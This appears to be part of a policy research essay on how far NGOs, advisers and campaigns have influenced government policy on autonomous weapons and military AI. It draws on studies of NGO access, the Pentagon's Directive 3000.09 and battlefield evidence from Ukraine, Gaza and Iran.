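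NGOs with more access rated their own influence higher in all five organisations. With other factors held constant, NGOs with many opportunities for access rated their influence higher than those with none, by about 1.6 points at the UN, 3.3 at the environment programme and 3.6 in the regional organisations. At the UN, NGOs that very commonly supplied information rated their influence about 2.3 points higher than those that supplied none. Neither having more staff nor mobilising the public through the media and protests made a clear difference there. A French diplomat told the researchers that a loud message is useless if it can't fit into the diplomatic process.

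The main weakness is that the NGOs rated their own influence. Tallberg and colleagues checked for exaggeration by comparing NGOs that depend on membership fees, and so have a motive to boast, with those that don't. They found no significant difference, and interviews with 19 officials didn't suggest one either. These checks could show that one kind of NGO exaggerates more than another, but not that they all exaggerate. An NGO that officials often consult may also feel more influential than it is, or officials may consult it because it was already influential.

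About 29% of the NGOs in the UN sample worked on security, among other subjects, and they rated their own influence about the same as other NGOs rated theirs. This is mildly encouraging for campaigners on military AI, but the security category could include peacebuilding as well as weapons, and the UN results come from at most 173 NGOs.

Tallberg and colleagues explain their results as an exchange in which NGOs provide information that officials need and get access in return. This fits part of the talks on autonomous weapons. A diplomat from a small mission may need someone to explain how target recognition works. The American and Russian delegations can ask their own ministries, and they know things about their weapons that no NGO can find out. Outsiders are therefore most useful to the governments that have the fewest weapons to give up.

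### Treaty commitments and policy output

*The impact of environmental interest groups in international negotiations* (Böhmelt and Betzold, 2013) measured what states agreed to, using experts' assessments of international environmental agreements from 1946 to 1998, so it didn't rely on NGOs' opinions of themselves. It counted participating groups by weighting each one by its access, so three groups with access scores of 1.5, 1.5 and 0.5 counted as about 2.6 groups.

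States made stronger commitments where environmental groups had more access and where more of them were active. The two factors also interacted, but not in the way Böhmelt and Betzold had predicted. They say explicitly that they found an association and make no claim about cause.

There are good reasons to doubt that the same association holds for weapons. An environmental group can test a river itself, and most countries gain if they all pollute less. But an army that gives up a useful weapon may lose a battle to one that doesn't. Böhmelt and Betzold also note that states often exclude groups from negotiations that are important to them, which would include most talks on advanced weapons. Their study measured only what states committed to, not whether they kept their word.

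Vikberg's working paper *Non-State Participation and Policy-Making Performance in International Organizations* deals better with events that affect everyone. It covers 15 decision-making bodies in eight organisations, including the World Health Organization and the International Whaling Commission, from 1975 to 2017. Vikberg compared two bodies of the same organisation in the same year, since both would have faced much the same crises and public attention. He checked whether the body with more outside participants went on to adopt more policies.

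Overall, including outsiders did not change what states did. But in bodies where outsiders could speak, ten more organisations were associated with roughly 4 or 5% more policies, while in bodies where they could only watch, ten more were associated with about 1 or 2% fewer. The benefit also shrank as the number of organisations grew, perhaps because delegates had too much information and too many interests to handle.

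None of the eight organisations Vikberg studied deals with weapons, so his findings may not apply to the CCW. If they do, the CCW ought to do well, because NGOs can usually speak there and not many attend. Vikberg also left out voting rules, since they hadn't changed in those eight organisations during the period, so his results can't show what extra participants achieve where one government can block everything. His data would also give ten weak resolutions more weight than one strong treaty.

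### When a powerful state wants NGOs in the room

*Allies of Convenience* (McWard 2023) argues that the United States has often given NGOs access for its own ends, whereas research so far has mostly treated access as something NGOs win. Its evidence includes over 1,000 archival documents on NGO participation at the World Bank from 1982 to 2011.

In the 1970s the United States was losing control of the World Bank. By 1981 it had voted against 112 loans because of human rights abuses in the borrowing countries, and the Bank had approved every one. That year the Bank adopted a formal procedure for working with NGOs. McWard argues that when American officials start to lose control of an organisation, they help NGOs gain access to it. The NGOs then act independently, but they dilute the influence of other governments and give the United States more chances to intervene. He calls this an "alliance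 of convenience" because both sides get something they want.

If McWard is right, an association between access and outcomes may partly reflect what the most powerful member wants. At the World Bank, NGOs' concerns about the environment and human rights often matched American complaints. On autonomous weapons, however, most NGOs want a treaty that the United States opposes.

The United States also needs allies less in security forums, where it can usually block what it dislikes. In 1945 its secretary of state, Edward Stettinius, pushed for NGOs to have access to ECOSOC but kept them out of the Security Council, where the United States would have a veto. In the CCW it has defended observers' right to speak, probably because they can't outvote it. McWard's argument implies that the United States would be more enthusiastic about NGOs in the General Assembly, where it keeps losing votes on autonomous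 weapons, but it stayed away from the Assembly's June 2026 exchange on military AI.

### The five levels applied to military AI

The table sets out the clearest change at each level, along with the main reason to doubt that outsiders caused it.

| Level | Clearest change | Evidence of outside influence | Main rival explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agenda | CCW talks on autonomous weapons from 2014 | Talks began 18 months after *Losing Humanity*; earlier appeals had failed | American drone strikes had already made unmanned aircraft controversial |
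| Wording of texts | "Human judgement and control" in the CCW draft | An NGO put "meaningful human control" into circulation in 2013 | Governments already used similar phrases and dropped "meaningful" |
| Declared positions | 76 states ready to negotiate by September 2026 | NGOs helped to organise regional conferences | Many of these states had no such weapons to give up |
| National law and policy | Limit on EU defence research money, 2021 | The European Parliament had backed the campaign's demand in 2018 | The limit doesn't apply to national budgets |
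| Procurement and conduct | Google's withdrawal from Project Maven | Thousands of employees protested | Other suppliers took over the work |

The case for outside influence is strongest in setting the agenda, because governments acted soon after a large NGO took up a request they had ignored from others. It is weakest in procurement and conduct, where the best example is a decision made by a company rather than an army.

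States that endorse one statement on military AI may also decline to endorse a later one. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a call for responsible military AI at the first REAIM summit in 2023. At the third, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the final document, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

### The American directive on autonomous weapons

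A Pentagon working group led by Paul Scharre, then an official there, was drafting Directive 3000.09, the best-known national policy on autonomous weapons, well before *Losing Humanity* came out in November 2012. The Pentagon issued the directive only two days after *Losing Humanity*, though people sometimes assume it was a response to the campaign.

The directive's stated purpose was to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", including those caused by software errors and enemy cyber attacks, as the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported at the time. Military commanders would worry about weapons attacking the wrong target even if no one had campaigned on the issue.

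The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't ban any type of weapon. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Some weapons are exempt, such as human-supervised missile defences on ships and bases, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

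At first, the Pentagon seems to have influenced its critics rather than the reverse. The directive defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can select and attack targets on its own. Christof Heyns used almost the same definition in his 2013 report to the UN, and campaigners and diplomats have used versions of it since.

When the Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023, it still had not adopted "meaningful human control", despite a decade of campaigning. The announcement, in ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), said that the core was unchanged and that the update reflected new technology, changes in the department's structure and a different security environment. Department rules also require officials to renew or cancel such directives after ten years. The Pentagon said the new version demonstrated its commitment to using autonomous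 weapons lawfully and responsibly.

Outsiders helped shape one addition to the 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, a requirement that the weapons comply with the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. One of those principles is that people can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of advisers from technology companies and universities, began working on the principles in 2018, the year of the protest at Google, and consulted academics, companies and the public for 15 months. But the Pentagon had chosen the advisers, and it had its own reasons to want an off switch.

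### The political declaration and what followed

In February 2023, three weeks after reissuing the directive, the United States proposed a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than 50 states eventually endorsed it. They agreed they should review weapons for legality, train users not to trust machines too readily, test systems thoroughly and have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses. Much of this resembled existing American policy.

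The US declaration offered governments an alternative to the treaty campaigners wanted, so campaigners had little reason to see it as a victory. Their pressure may still have helped bring it about, since Washington would have had less reason to seek dozens of signatures for its own approach without growing calls for a treaty. If so, outsiders influenced the US decision to propose international guidelines but had much less effect on the content of those guidelines.

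In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. Bajak (2023) reported in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* that the programme might force earlier choices about which weapons could be trusted to kill on their own. By the deadline the armed forces had reportedly received hundreds of systems rather than thousands, mainly because of technical and production problems, so the shortfall is not evidence of restraint.

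American policy has since moved away from caution. On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Defense Department, issued an AI strategy headed "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". Citing documents seen by Bloomberg, Amoussou (2026) reports in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* that in April the department approved a new targeting doctrine, which gives AI a larger part in choosing targets.

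Next, on 5 June, President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. In March the Congressional Research Service (2026) had still listed the 2023 version as the latest. The memorandum's purpose, as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the Pentagon must then review the directive every year, which is the directive's first fixed review cycle. The 90 days ended on 3 September, the day before the CCW's expert group adopted its weakened report in Geneva.

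Some members of Congress objected. Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth a week after the memorandum, asking how he would protect American troops, allies and partners if the Pentagon shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which would write into law requirements for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons. Its opening lines also provide for a policy on "maximizing autonomy", so its sponsors evidently didn't want to look opposed to the weapons. A Senate panel approved rules on the subject that summer, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

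The senators argued about safety and used the directive's own term, "judgment". They were mostly defending a policy that officials had written without the campaign. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February probably did more than the UN talks to interest them. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* mentions that people used the directive's definitions in that dispute.

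DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) says the department has disclosed very little about how it applies the review or to which weapons, so it is difficult to check what the directive has prevented. Meanwhile, the armed forces are reorganising to use more autonomous weapons. Two months after Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, an internal memo set deadlines for establishing it, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

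### A government that changed its position

The Dutch government changed its position after asking outsiders for written advice. In 2015 its advisory councils on international affairs and international law, whose members include many academics, recommended meaningful human control but advised against a moratorium, and the government agreed. In December 2021 the same councils recommended working for a ban on fully autonomous weapons and rules for partially autonomous ones. The government broadly accepted this advice in June 2022 and began to support a new CCW protocol.

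Russia invaded Ukraine between the second report and the Dutch government's reply. That should have made a NATO member less willing to limit its weapons, so the invasion is a poor explanation for the change, which makes the advice look more important. But the Dutch peace group PAX had also lobbied for a treaty for years, and France and Germany were moving towards the same combination of a ban and rules. The Dutch joined them and four other European countries in a proposal that July. The advisers may have given ministers a respectable reason to adopt a position their allies were already moving towards.

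The new position also required the Dutch armed forces to give up little. The Dutch ban would cover weapons that operate entirely outside human control, which the armed forces said they didn't want anyway, and the Netherlands has continued to invest in drones. The United States had weapons in development that a treaty might restrict, and it conceded much less to its critics. The two cases fit the idea that advice works best when the armed forces have to give up little to follow it, though two cases can't prove that.

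### Is there any restraint on the battlefield?

The best evidence that the norm affects how wars are fought would be a record of a commander or legal adviser saying that an army held back from something militarily useful because a person would not have had enough control. No such record has come to light from Ukraine, Gaza or Iran.

In Ukraine, an operator usually chooses the target, and software guides the drone over the last stretch, where jamming would cut the operator's link to it. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, reported in 2025 that such guidance could raise the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to around 70–80%. Few armies at war would give up that improvement. The Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* in 2023 that its drones had carried out some attacks without an operator's involvement.

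The software's limits explain the operator's continued role more simply than the norm does. Software still confuses vehicles and can't reliably tell Ukrainian soldiers from Russian ones. Developers have also been working to hand more of the process to machines. Evidence of a norm would be much stronger if Ukrainian units kept operators in charge after the software had become clearly better at choosing targets.

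In Gaza, people formally approved the targets. Citing Israeli intelligence officers, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* reported in April 2024 that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm it was a man. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts examined each target independently.

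If the officers' account is right, Israel could truthfully say that humans made the decisions, though they had almost no time to judge them. Campaigners object to this kind of human control in name only, but a treaty limited to autonomous weapons might have made no difference.

In the war with Iran that began in February 2026, American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and used AI to help find and rank them. Admiral Brad Cooper, their regional commander, said that humans would always make the final decisions about what to shoot and when, but he gave no figures on how long those decisions took. The targeting doctrine that expanded the role of AI followed in April, so the Pentagon doesn't seem to have concluded from the campaign that it had gone too far with AI.

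The assurances from Cooper and the Israeli army still matter somewhat. Finnemore and Sikkink look for norms in the way governments justify themselves, and nobody would bother to promise human decisions if machine decisions were acceptable. But armies had insisted on human command long before 2012, partly because of the laws of war and partly because officers want to know what their weapons are doing. The assurances also put very little limit on a war, because armies can meet them however quickly people give approval.

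The available evidence probably understates restraint. Reporters can find an officer who regrets a strike more easily than they can learn of a strike that a lawyer stopped. Armies also keep their weapons reviews secret, as the Pentagon does, so the public might never hear of a weapon that reviewers rejected on ethical grounds. These gaps are a reason to be unsure whether the norm works on the battlefield, but they aren't evidence that it does.

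### Do norms work slowly, or stop at military advantage?

An optimist would say that it is far too early to judge. Women's suffrage took generations to spread, while governments have discussed autonomous weapons for only 12 years. Norms can also affect states that reject a treaty, as the norm against landmines long affected American conduct. On this view, the yearly votes, the CCW draft and the generals' assurances are making it politically harder to let machines kill. The optimist would expect armies to design their weapons with this in mind, and companies to find it harder to hire people for the worst projects.

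Recent changes in the countries that matter most count against this view. The United States used to back the General Assembly's resolutions and now opposes them, and it loosened its targeting doctrine after using AI in a major war. A norm that was slowly gaining strength should have made such moves harder to defend, yet the government announced its ambitions openly. If optimists treat progress as confirming the theory but dismiss every setback as temporary, no evidence could show the theory to be wrong.

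Most of the record fits the sceptical view that outsiders influence states only until a military advantage is at stake. Governments agreed to talk because talking required them to give up little, and many of those that backed a treaty would have given up nothing under it. Drones that could finish an attack autonomously spread as soon as jamming made them useful, and five countries left the landmine treaty when they felt threatened.

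Opponents of new rules work hard on the wording, which is difficult to explain if norms have no effect on powerful states. The United States lobbied other governments over the CCW draft, and Russia held out over the word "negotiate", when both could have signed a vague treaty and ignored it. They seem to think that a rule could restrict them later, or at least embarrass them and affect what their allies will buy and use.

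Armies often disagree about what gives them a military advantage, and outsiders can take part in that argument. The sceptic also overlooks this, treating advantage as fixed and obvious to everyone. The Red Cross joined such an argument with its 1996 study questioning the usefulness of landmines, as did American strategists when they persuaded both superpowers that missile defences could make them less safe. With AI, an engineer who shows that a targeting system fails in fog, or that tired officers approve whatever it suggests, may change a general's view of the system's worth. The army would then limit the system in its own interest. Neither the optimist nor the sceptic says much about this route, though it may be the most promising one for outsiders who understand the technology.

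The sceptic's account fits what armies have done with AI so far better than the optimist's does. The yearly review of Directive 3000.09 could help to keep testing both accounts, as long as the Pentagon publishes the results. The requirement for human judgement will be hardest to keep when autonomous weapons clearly outperform those that wait for a human decision. If officials keep it even then, military advantage alone would be a poor explanation. If they drop it and few allies object, the optimist would have to explain what effect the norm had had.
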